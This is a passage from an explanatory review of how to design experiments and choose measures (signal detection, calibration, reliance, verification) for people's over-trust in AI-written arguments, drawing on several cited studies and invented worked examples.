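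The share of unsupported arguments matters too. An even split gives the most information for a given number of passages, but readers who notice many bad arguments may become unusually suspicious. If only one argument in ten is unsupported, readers may be less suspicious, but the researcher needs 100 passages to include ten unsupported ones. Half of Theta's answers were wrong in Kim and colleagues' experiment, as were about 30% of GPT-4o's predictions in Marusich and colleagues'. Neither study varied the share. A researcher could measure its effect by giving one group an even split and another group mostly supported arguments. Telling people after each answer whether they were right, as Marusich and colleagues did, would gradually reveal the share.

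### Adding one feature at a time

The same design can test citations, definitions, warrants and transitions. Varying all of them along with support and polish would require 64 versions of each passage, so running a separate experiment for each feature and keeping the polish constant is more practical.

| Feature | Versions that differ in support | Versions that differ on the surface |
|---|---|---|
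| Citation | The cited page reports the trial, or only discusses quizzes in general | With or without a citation number |
| Definition | "Durable" means lasting six months, and the trial tests pupils after six months or on the same day | "Durable learning" or "durable consolidation", with the same definition |
| Warrant | The passage adds that homework at these schools consists of rereading notes, or that it is due every Monday | With or without the sentence about Mondays |
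| Transition | The conclusion follows from the evidence, or it doesn't | With or without "therefore" |

The examples about warrants use the unsupported version of the quiz passage. The sentence about rereading supplies the missing link, while the sentence about homework being due on Mondays is irrelevant to the recommendation. If the sentence about Mondays still makes readers more likely to accept the argument, they are giving credit for a detail that doesn't support it.

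Citations need care because a citation number can also link to the evidence. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the answers without citations also gave people no sources to check. To test the number alone, a researcher can put the same link below every passage and vary only whether a number appears in the text.

### Why the experiment needs many passages

Suppose readers accept the polished version of the argument about quizzes more often than the plain version. The cause could be something peculiar to that passage, such as an awkward phrase in the plain version. Adding readers won't reveal this, because everyone who reads the plain version will see the same phrase.

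Before their online study, Väth and colleagues gave 887 university students the item about overestimating other people's knowledge. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2, which suggests that neuroscience puts readers off. The same item produced a similar pattern online, but across all 18 items in that study, neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise. The classroom result therefore seems to be partly peculiar to that item, which the researchers couldn't have discovered by testing that item alone, even with 887 students.

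A simple calculation shows the limit. Let *s* be the standard deviation of polish's effect across passages, and *k* the number of passages. Even with an unlimited number of readers, the standard error of the average effect can't fall below

*s* / √*k*

Suppose polish raises ratings by 0.4 points on average, and the effect has a standard deviation of 0.8 across passages. With four passages, the standard error is at least 0.4, so the researcher can't reliably distinguish the effect from zero. With 64 passages, the standard error can fall to 0.1.

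Simulations based on an experiment in another field show the same problem. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) estimated how often an online language-production experiment would detect a real effect. With 20 items, the chance stayed below 60% even with 96 participants, whereas with 90 items, 45 participants were enough to exceed 80%.

The statistical analysis has to account for differences between passages as well as between readers, since some conclusions seem plausible to nearly everyone. A mixed-effects model can do this by treating readers and passages as random effects, meaning samples from larger groups that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* gives the example of syllogism research, where the goal is to learn about syllogisms in general and not only the ones in the experiment. According to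 *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), stimuli such as passages can be treated as random effects even if the researcher didn't pick them at random, as long as the researcher could have chosen others.

In the notation that statistical software commonly uses, the model for the two-by-two design is

acceptance ~ support \* polish + (support \* polish | reader) + (support \* polish | passage)

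The first part estimates the average effects of support and polish, and whether the effect of polish depends on support. The terms in brackets give each reader and each passage their own starting level (a random intercept) and their own response to support and polish (random slopes). Kim and colleagues included random intercepts for people and questions but no random slopes, so their model didn't allow the effect of explanations to vary between questions. Marusich and colleagues compared participants' average accuracy and reliance without modelling differences between cases.

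An analysis that ignores differences between passages can produce false positives. *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* simulated experiments in which each condition used different stimuli and there was no real effect. An analysis that allowed only for differences between participants found a significant effect in 11% to 32% of simulations across several designs, although the intended rate was 5%. Mixed-effects models kept the rate below 9%. Writing four versions of each passage makes the conditions more comparable, but polish will still affect some passages more than others.

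Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for experiments that measure reaction times. If each reader judged 40 passages, ten in each combination of support and polish, 160 readers would provide that many. If each judged only 20 of the 40, the experiment would need 320 readers. Ratings of arguments may need more or fewer observations, so the researcher should run a small pilot and use its results to simulate experiments of different sizes.

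### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before collecting the main data, the researcher should publish a plan that states the main question, the number of readers and passages, the statistical model and the rules for excluding readers. In this design, the main question is usually whether polish makes readers more likely to accept unsupported arguments, and whether that effect is larger than it is for supported arguments. Without a plan, a researcher who measures trust, confidence, reading time and decisions can easily find some difference and present it as the one they were looking for.

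Kim and colleagues excluded 12 of their 320 participants under rules they had set beforehand, mostly for failing an attention check or finishing in under five minutes. Väth and colleagues intended to recruit 1,000 people but ran out of time at 584, of whom only 430 gave any usable ratings. Contrary to their plan, they then included people who had rated fewer than four explanations. They reported the change and repeated the analysis with only the people who had rated all four, which gave much the same results.

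A replication should use new passages as well as new readers. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends this because reusing the old passages could reproduce a result that depends on their peculiarities. The replication may also need more passages than the original experiment to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

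## Calculating over-trust from readers' responses

Suppose a researcher runs the two-by-two experiment from the last section, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported arguments. The invented results below show how often readers accepted each kind.

| Wording | Supported arguments accepted | Unsupported arguments accepted | Mean acceptance | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |
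| Polished | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |

Mean acceptance rises by 15 points, which could be good or bad. Discernment, the difference between readers' acceptance of supported and unsupported arguments, falls from 30 points to 20. Polish makes readers accept more of both kinds, but it raises acceptance of unsupported arguments twice as much.

A decision is correct if the reader accepts a supported argument or rejects an unsupported one. With plain wording, readers are right about 70% of the supported arguments and 60% of the unsupported ones, so their overall accuracy is 65%. With polished wording, their overall accuracy is 60%.

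Accuracy depends on the share of arguments that are supported, though. If nine in ten were supported and readers responded in the same way, accuracy would rise from 69% with plain wording to 76% with polished wording. Polish would improve accuracy whenever more than two-thirds of the arguments were supported, because the extra supported arguments that readers accepted would outnumber the extra unsupported ones. A report of accuracy therefore needs to state the share of supported arguments.

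### Telling arguments apart and being willing to accept them

Discernment can change simply because readers become more willing to accept arguments in general. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell supported arguments from unsupported ones. It assumes that each argument gives a reader an impression of its strength, and that the reader accepts the argument if the impression passes a threshold. Supported arguments give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap in how strong they seem, so readers accept some unsupported arguments and reject some supported ones.

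The hit rate, *H*, is the share of supported arguments that readers accept. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of unsupported arguments that they accept. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0, larger shares give positive numbers and smaller shares give negative ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas for sensitivity, *d*′, and the criterion, *c*:

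*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

| Wording | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.524 | −0.253 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Polished | 0.842 | 0.253 | 0.59 | −0.55 |

Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions that supported and unsupported arguments leave on readers. At 0, readers can't tell the two kinds of argument apart. Polish lowered sensitivity from 0.78 to 0.59, making them harder to distinguish.

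The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. At 0, readers are as likely to accept an unsupported argument as to reject a supported one. A negative value means they lean towards accepting, so the move from −0.14 to −0.55 shows that polish made nearly neutral readers lenient.

The raw difference can mislead because it depends on readers' leniency as well as their sensitivity. If polish had made readers more lenient but left their sensitivity (*d*′) at 0.78, readers who accepted 60% of unsupported arguments would have accepted 85% of supported ones. Discernment would have fallen from 30 points to 25 even though readers were just as good at telling the arguments apart.

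A lenient criterion can be the right choice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection to study how people respond to AI advice. In one dataset, people on their own spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the AI system was right 87% of the time. These people would have done better by accepting more of its advice, even without getting better at recognising its errors. The best criterion also depends on whether it is worse to accept a bad argument or to reject a good one.

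If a reader accepts every supported argument, *H* is 1 and *z*(*H*) is infinite, so neither score has a finite value. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) handles this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The formulas for both scores also assume that impressions of supported and unsupported arguments are equally spread out, and a single pair of acceptance rates isn't enough to test this.

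Scores for individual readers can be unreliable, especially for sensitivity. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* reports that the reliability of people's scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for their acceptance threshold but 0.68 for their sensitivity to truth. A researcher who wants to identify the most discerning readers will need many more arguments per reader than a researcher who only compares groups.

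When readers give ratings instead of decisions, the researcher has to choose which ratings count as acceptance. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* counted scores of six to ten as acceptance. A higher cut-off would have made the same people look more cautious, so it is best to choose the cut-off before collecting data.

### Two published results in these terms

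*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* shows how much the choice of measure matters. Participants judged answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Some saw only the answer, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation, including the model's reasoning trace (the text it produces while working towards an answer). The last two columns are calculated from the published acceptance rates using the formulas above.

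| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw reasoning traces accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was as high as that of people who saw reasons for and against. The two groups differed mainly in their criterion, or how readily they accepted an answer. The abstract instead says that traces made people accept more answers whether or not they were right, and that only the reasons for and against improved sensitivity.

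These estimates are not very certain. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged four right and four wrong answers, so every percentage rests on about 100 judgements. The trace raised discernment by 15 points over the answer alone, but the standard error of that difference is about 10 points, and probably more because each person gave several judgements.

The study's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the invented data, the equivalent is the share of accepted arguments that are unsupported, which rises from 36% with plain wording to 43% with polished wording. If only one argument in ten were unsupported, these figures would be 6% and 8%, even though readers would accept supported and unsupported arguments at the same rates as before. False trust can also be low for a reader who rejects nearly everything. In the study, it was highest (47.3%)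 for people who saw no explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations created false trust.

Ease of reading doesn't have to reduce sensitivity. In *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (Fort and Shulman, 2024), 1,019 people did an easy or difficult task before trying to identify misinformation. They either read a message in simple or complex words or named two or eight leaders of technology companies. People who found the task easier felt more able to understand current events, and those who felt more able were better at detecting misinformation. The researchers controlled only the task's difficulty, so these two relationships may have other causes. The ease also came from an earlier task, whereas polished writing makes the argument itself feel easy.

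### Measuring confidence

A reader's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the reader is right. Suppose readers in the invented experiment also state how likely each of their decisions is to match the experts' view. Their average confidence is 70% with plain wording and 80% with polished wording. Subtracting accuracy gives their overconfidence:

plain: 70% − 65% = 5 points

polished: 80% − 60% = 20 points

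Polish therefore made readers more confident but less accurate. Measuring confidence separately from acceptance is useful because the two don't always go together. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people gave some hasty generalisations fairly high ratings for logic but reported low confidence in their judgement.

An average can hide errors in opposite directions. If a reader is 90% confident about half of the arguments and 50% confident about the rest, but right about 70% of each, the average overconfidence is zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by grouping decisions with similar confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each group, weighted by how many decisions the group contains:

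ECE = Σ (share of decisions in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

This reader has an ECE of 20 points, but a reader who is always 20 points too cautious would get the same score because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

The Brier score assesses confidence and accuracy together. It is the average squared difference between confidence *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one:

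Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If every reader of the plain wording states exactly 70% each time, the score is

0.65 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.35 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.23

When the wording is polished and readers report a constant confidence of 80%, the Brier score is 0.28, worse than always answering 50%. About a quarter of the increase comes from lower accuracy and the rest from greater overconfidence. The Brier score alone wouldn't show this split. It also gets worse when the arguments are harder, so comparing scores from different sets of passages can be misleading.

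Readers can be well calibrated on average and still be unable to tell which of their decisions are wrong. If readers of the plain wording said 65% every time, their overconfidence and ECE would both be zero, but their confidence wouldn't help them decide which arguments to check again. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Random confidence ratings give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so it doesn't change if everyone's confidence is too high by the same amount.

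People also find it easier to tell which of their decisions are right when the task is easier. To allow for this, researchers can calculate meta-*d*′, a version of sensitivity based on people's confidence ratings, and divide it by *d*′, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) does for language models.

### What users think a model knows

Confidence can also mean how sure a user is that an AI system's answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared users' confidence with model confidence, the probability that the model assigned to its answer. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in January 2025.

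The study had 301 American participants. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the main comparison, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They couldn't see the model's confidence.

| Model | AUC of model confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
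|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users were only slightly better than chance at telling which answers were right, although the models' probabilities contained much more information about this. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, in that users' confidence had a much higher ECE than the models' did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because users overestimated the models' accuracy.

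The choice of questions probably widened both gaps. The researchers selected questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models were only 50% to 63% accurate on them. Users who expected the models to perform as they do on ordinary questions would look overconfident. A wide range of model confidence also makes it easier to use that confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

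The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one had 34. The shortest responses, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest responses, with moderate statistical evidence that there was no real difference. In signal detection terms, length appears to have shifted the criterion without improving sensitivity.

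People were also much less confident in the model's answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings from cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, and both gaps narrowed. However, no participant used a system that adjusted its wording to its confidence. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions also didn't become more accurate, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model when it sounded unsure.

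These results concern whether answers are right, not whether the evidence supports them. Even for correctness, a model's confidence is an imperfect measure, particularly when the model states it in words or numbers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence averaged 88% while their accuracy was 79%, and that they were more overconfident on harder questions. A user who was as confident as the model would then be overconfident too.

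Later studies have tested related questions, but not in the same way:

- In the DeepSeek R1 study above, people who saw only the answer could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations seemed to help somewhat, in contrast to the longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.
- In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When they saw its explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.
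- *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people who used language models were more confident than people who didn't, but also better calibrated. When they were completely confident, they scored about 45% on average, compared with 35% for people without a model. Both groups were still badly overconfident.

The biology result shows that a rise in confidence isn't enough to establish over-trust. If accuracy rises more than confidence does, people can become both more confident and better calibrated.

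### Measuring reliance

Some readers who accept a recommendation already agreed with it, so the argument didn't change their decision. To measure how much readers rely on an argument, the researcher has to ask them for a decision both before and after they read it. Among readers who disagreed at first, over-reliance means switching to a recommendation that the evidence doesn't support, and under-reliance means failing to switch to one that it does.

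Suppose 35 of every 100 readers agree with each recommendation at the start, the other 65 disagree, and none of the 35 changes their mind. After reading a plain, unsupported argument, 40 readers accept the recommendation, so five have switched. After reading a polished one, 60 accept it, so 25 have switched.

| Wording | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 / 65 = 8% | 30 / 65 = 46% |
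| Polished | 25 / 65 = 38% | 20 / 65 = 31% |

Over-reliance has increased fivefold, although acceptance of unsupported arguments rose only from 40% to 60%. Both figures are correct, but they use different denominators. Many studies instead count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person thought before, so readers need to check the definition before comparing figures.

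Asking for a decision first can also change behaviour, because people may defend what they have already said. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI system switched to its advice in 34% of cases when it was right and in 20% when it was wrong. These averages imply a *d*′ of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6. People were poor at telling good advice from bad and leaned towards rejecting advice, whereas the readers in the invented experiment leaned towards accepting it. Most of the advice was bare predictions, on subjects such as skin lesions and online reviews, and a written argument might be harder to resist.

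Weight of advice measures how far people move towards advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the reader ignored the argument's advice, and 1 means that the reader adopted it completely. Suppose a reader first gives a recommendation a 40% chance of being right. The argument presents the recommendation as correct, so its advice counts as 100%. If the reader's estimate rises to 70% after reading the argument, the weight is (70 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 0.5.

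Here are some invented averages for readers who start at 40%:

| Wording | After a supported argument | After an unsupported argument | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% (weight 0.5) | 52% (weight 0.2) | 0.35 |
| Polished | 76% (weight 0.6) | 64% (weight 0.4) | 0.5 |

The weight has doubled for unsupported arguments and barely changed for supported ones. An average of 0.5 doesn't show this difference, and may look like a sensible compromise between ignoring an argument and adopting it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* mentions a similar objection by Schemmer and colleagues, who argue that weight of advice doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. Reporting the weight separately for supported and unsupported arguments would address this.

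The measure also gives odd results when a reader's first estimate is already close to the advice. If the advice is 100%, a reader who moves from 98% to 99% has a weight of 0.5, the same as one who moves from 40% to 70%. If the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined.

### Measuring checks

The verification rate is the share of arguments for which readers open a source. Some studies instead use the share of citations that readers open. Suppose readers check 30% of the plain arguments and 20% of the polished ones. Polish has made them less likely to check, but that isn't necessarily a mistake. A reader who notices that a trial never tested homework can reject the recommendation without opening a source.

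A high rate of checking can also be misleading, because readers may open a page without comparing it with the sentence that cites it. The rate depends on what counts as a check. Ding and colleagues, for example, counted even hovering over a citation number.

It is more informative to combine checking with the decision. Here are invented results for 100 unsupported arguments in each wording:

| Wording | Accepted without opening a source | Accepted after opening a source | Rejected |
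|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Polished | 54 | 6 | 40 |

Most of the extra acceptance comes from readers who didn't check, so the next step would be to find out whether checking would have helped them notice the problem. If acceptance after checking had risen instead, the researcher would look into why readers missed the problem in the source. The table can't show that checking prevents mistakes, because readers choose which arguments to check.

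### What a question about trust can establish

The simplest way to study trust is to ask people about it. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested CoSLR, an AI system that drafts research questions, searches, summaries and reports for systematic literature reviews. Users must approve its work at several points before it continues. Sixty-three people tried it for about 15 minutes and then answered a questionnaire. Among other questions, they rated how much they trusted the generated summaries and reports "without additional human checking", from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

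Twenty-two people (34.9%) answered 4 or 5, another 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third were willing to accept the system's summaries and reports without checking them.

Many participants reported high trust after a short trial, even though the system was designed to encourage checking. Their answers also varied, which is useful for planning an experiment. People who reported more trust tended to expect larger time savings, although the correlation was weak (0.30). Nobody completed a full review, so Islam and colleagues suspect that both answers partly reflect a general attitude towards AI.

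But a high trust rating doesn't mean a reader would skip checking. The question didn't cover what participants would do with a summary for their own review, and the study didn't record how carefully they examined the system's work. Someone who answers 4 might still open the sources before publishing, and someone who answers 2 might be too busy to check.

The answers also can't show over-trust, because the study didn't compare them with the quality of the summaries. A rating of 4 might be reasonable if nearly all the summaries were accurate, but even a 3 might be too high if many were wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time gave equal trust ratings to genuine explanations and to ones that didn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Trust ratings can therefore fail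 to reflect differences in quality, even when a researcher knows what those differences are.

The exact share is uncertain too. The 63 participants were volunteers, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, whom the team recruited through a university website, LinkedIn and email. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 47%. High trust was more common among people who didn't identify as researchers (43.5%) than among those who did (30.0%), but with so few participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

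Islam and colleagues recommend that future studies directly observe whether people check the summaries. Researchers could, for example, put known errors into some of the summaries and record which sources people open and which summaries they approve. The same people could answer the trust question, which would show whether their ratings predict what they do.

### Choosing a measure

No single measure of over-trust covers acceptance, confidence and checking, so the choice of measure depends on the research question. In the table, "verdicts" are the experts' judgements of whether the evidence supports each argument.

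| Question | Measure | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do readers accept more arguments? | Mean acceptance | Decisions | Doesn't show whether the arguments deserved it |
| Do readers favour supported arguments? | Discernment, *H* − *F* | Decisions and verdicts | Can change when only readers' willingness to accept changes |
| Can readers tell supported arguments from unsupported ones? | Sensitivity, *d*′ | Decisions and verdicts | Assumes equally spread impressions; unreliable for individuals |
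| How readily do readers accept arguments? | Criterion, *c* | Decisions and verdicts | The best value depends on the mix of arguments and the cost of each error |
| How often are readers right? | Accuracy | Decisions and verdicts | Depends on the mix of arguments |
| How many accepted arguments are unsupported? | False trust | Decisions and verdicts | Depends on the mix; can look good if readers reject nearly everything |
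| Are readers too confident on average? | Overconfidence | Decisions, verdicts and confidence | Errors in opposite directions cancel out |
| Does each level of confidence match accuracy? | Expected calibration error | Many decisions, with verdicts and confidence | Ignores the direction of the error |
| How good are confidence and accuracy together? | Brier score | Decisions, verdicts and confidence | Doesn't show which of the two is at fault |
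| Are readers more confident when they are right? | AUC | Decisions, verdicts and confidence | Misses confidence that is too high across the board |
| Do arguments change minds when they should? | Over-reliance and under-reliance | Decisions before and after reading, and verdicts | Stating a decision first may make readers defend it |
| How far do arguments move readers? | Weight of advice | Estimates before and after reading | The average doesn't separate good advice from bad |
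| Do readers check sources? | Verification rate | Records of what readers open | Opening a source isn't the same as checking it well |
| Do readers say they trust the text? | Trust rating | A questionnaire | Shows neither what readers do nor whether the trust is deserved |

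## Helping readers judge support

Designers of AI systems can display aids next to an answer to help readers judge its support. An aid is useful if it improves discernment, so that readers accept supported claims more often relative to unsupported ones. An aid that only makes readers more or less trusting prevents some mistakes and causes others.

The table imagines six aids beside the quiz passage and summarises how each affected discernment in experiments.

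| Aid | What it could show beside the quiz passage | Effect on discernment |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The chatbot can make mistakes | Better in one experiment; another couldn't measure it |
| AI label | A model wrote the passage | Unclear |
| Retrieved passages | The paragraph in source 1 that reports the trial | About the same as the full text, in less time |
| Model explanation | Reasons to accept the passage | Worse when the model argues for the answer |
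| Claim-and-evidence display | Sentence 3 has no matching evidence, and the passage leaves out that the test was on the same day | Not measured |
| Evidence indicator | "1 of 2 claims verified" | Much better if the indicator is always right |

None of these is designed to point out the passage's main gap, which is that the trial never tested homework.

### Warnings

The easiest aid to provide is a one-sentence warning. OpenAI, for example, tells ChatGPT users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Researchers in Germany tested a stronger warning in an experiment published in 2026. They asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. All of them read a conversation on the subject between a user and a chatbot called ChatAI, and half also read that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be poor.

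The warning had no significant effect on how objective or trustworthy people found the chatbot, or on how credible they found its information. With this sample size, the researchers had a 92% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so a large effect is unlikely, but they could have missed a small one.

Everything ChatAI wrote in the conversation was correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether the warning helped people notice errors. If the warning had lowered trust, it would have made people doubt accurate information.

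In an older experiment that did include errors, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar and colleagues had 419 people rate the accuracy of answers that were genuine, slightly wrong or badly wrong. A warning about possible inaccuracies improved discernment, helping people detect the wrong answers without significantly changing how they rated the genuine ones. Such warnings have since become familiar, and people may now pay less attention to them.

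A warning that appears beside every answer doesn't show readers which answers are wrong. It can help them tell only by making them read more carefully, and people who doubt a system in general don't necessarily do that. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues in which warnings reduced people's trust in an AI system but not their reliance on particular misleading articles.

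### Labels that disclose AI authorship

A label such as "Made with AI" identifies who or what wrote a text. Several studies have found that disclosing AI use makes readers trust the text or its author less. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosure consistently reduced trust in people and organisations. It also cites a study in which readers rated identical texts far more positively when labelled "Human" than when labelled "AI". Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI labels made news headlines seem less accurate even when the headlines were true.

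Akpinar and colleagues' own experiment, from January 2026, seems to conflict with these findings. Their 69 participants, most of whom had or were working towards doctorates, rated abstracts of machine-learning papers. The abstracts were either written by humans, written by humans and then edited by a small open model, or written entirely by the model. One group knew which kind they were reading, while the other had to guess. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

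| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues write that participants were neutral when they didn't know a model was involved and reported positive trust when they did, even for abstracts the model had written. They base this on tests of whether each average rating differs from zero. For the model's abstracts, the average was significantly above zero when participants knew (0.54) but not when they didn't (0.51), even though the two averages are almost the same. Ratings were clearly higher with disclosure only for abstracts that people had at least partly written.

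The group that had to guess also differed from ordinary readers in having to estimate how likely it was that a model had been involved, which may have made them suspicious of everything they read. They identified the type of abstract correctly only 35 times out of 98, about as often as chance would predict. Telling the other group who wrote each abstract removed this uncertainty, which favored the human originals.

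The conflict is therefore smaller than it looks. Studies that find a penalty often compare an AI label with no label or with a human one. Akpinar and colleagues' informed readers also trusted the model's abstracts less on average than those by people, although the study was too small to establish a difference of that size. People may prefer human authors to models and still prefer knowing who wrote a text to having to guess.

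Neither kind of study shows whether readers can tell which texts deserve their trust, which is the more useful question. A label might help readers choose between a person's text and a model's if one kind is usually better supported, but it can't help them choose between two texts with the same label.

### Showing passages or explanations

Showing readers a passage from the source lets them compare it with the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 American adults, who checked answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% were wrong because the researchers had also asked the model for plausible errors.

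One group could consult the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and a third saw a model's explanation.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI behind the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

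The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant, so explanations might seem the best choice because they saved the most time. But overall accuracy hides a large difference in how people treated wrong answers. If *H* is the share of right answers that people accepted and *F* the share of wrong ones, then

accuracy = 0.7*H* + 0.3(1 − *F*)

acceptance = 0.7*H* + 0.3*F*

Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives

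*F* = (0.3 + acceptance − accuracy) / 0.6

The next table shows estimates of both rates from these equations, along with the signal detection scores from the last section. Discernment is calculated before rounding.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Discernment | 65 points | 65 points | 39 points |
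| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Criterion, *c* | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.15 |

People with explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article. Their overall accuracy was only slightly lower because most answers were right, and readers who accept answers too readily still judge those correctly. If half the answers had been wrong and people had responded in the same way, accuracy would have been 82% with the article, 82% with the paragraphs and 69% with explanations.

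Sensitivity was similar in all three groups, so explanations seem mainly to have made people more lenient. That comparison is rough, because *d*′ changes a lot with small errors when acceptance is close to 100%. Kim and colleagues also found that explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

The experiment's design put explanations at some disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would assess whether each answer was correct and explain its assessment. But they had prompted the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes produced objections anyway. Participants who expected an independent check had good reason to trust the explanations. Explanations that gave the case for and against an answer might help readers more.

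People who saw the three paragraphs rejected more right answers than people with the full article, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer. This mattered most for answers that summarised or listed several points, where people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, and people with paragraphs came in between. For short facts such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate.

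The software also chose paragraphs that resembled the answer, so it could miss one that contradicted the answer in different words. A designer could reduce this risk by linking each paragraph to its place in the full text.

Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who had rarely or never opened the material. Their results therefore describe people who use an aid, which many ordinary readers may not do.

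### Matching claims with evidence

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, an interface that compares the claims in an AI-generated answer with claims from a set of papers. A model extracts the papers' claims in advance. When a user asks a question, one model call writes an answer and another splits it into claims. The system then looks for claims in the papers that have the same meaning as those in the answer and shows them in teal cards. Red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

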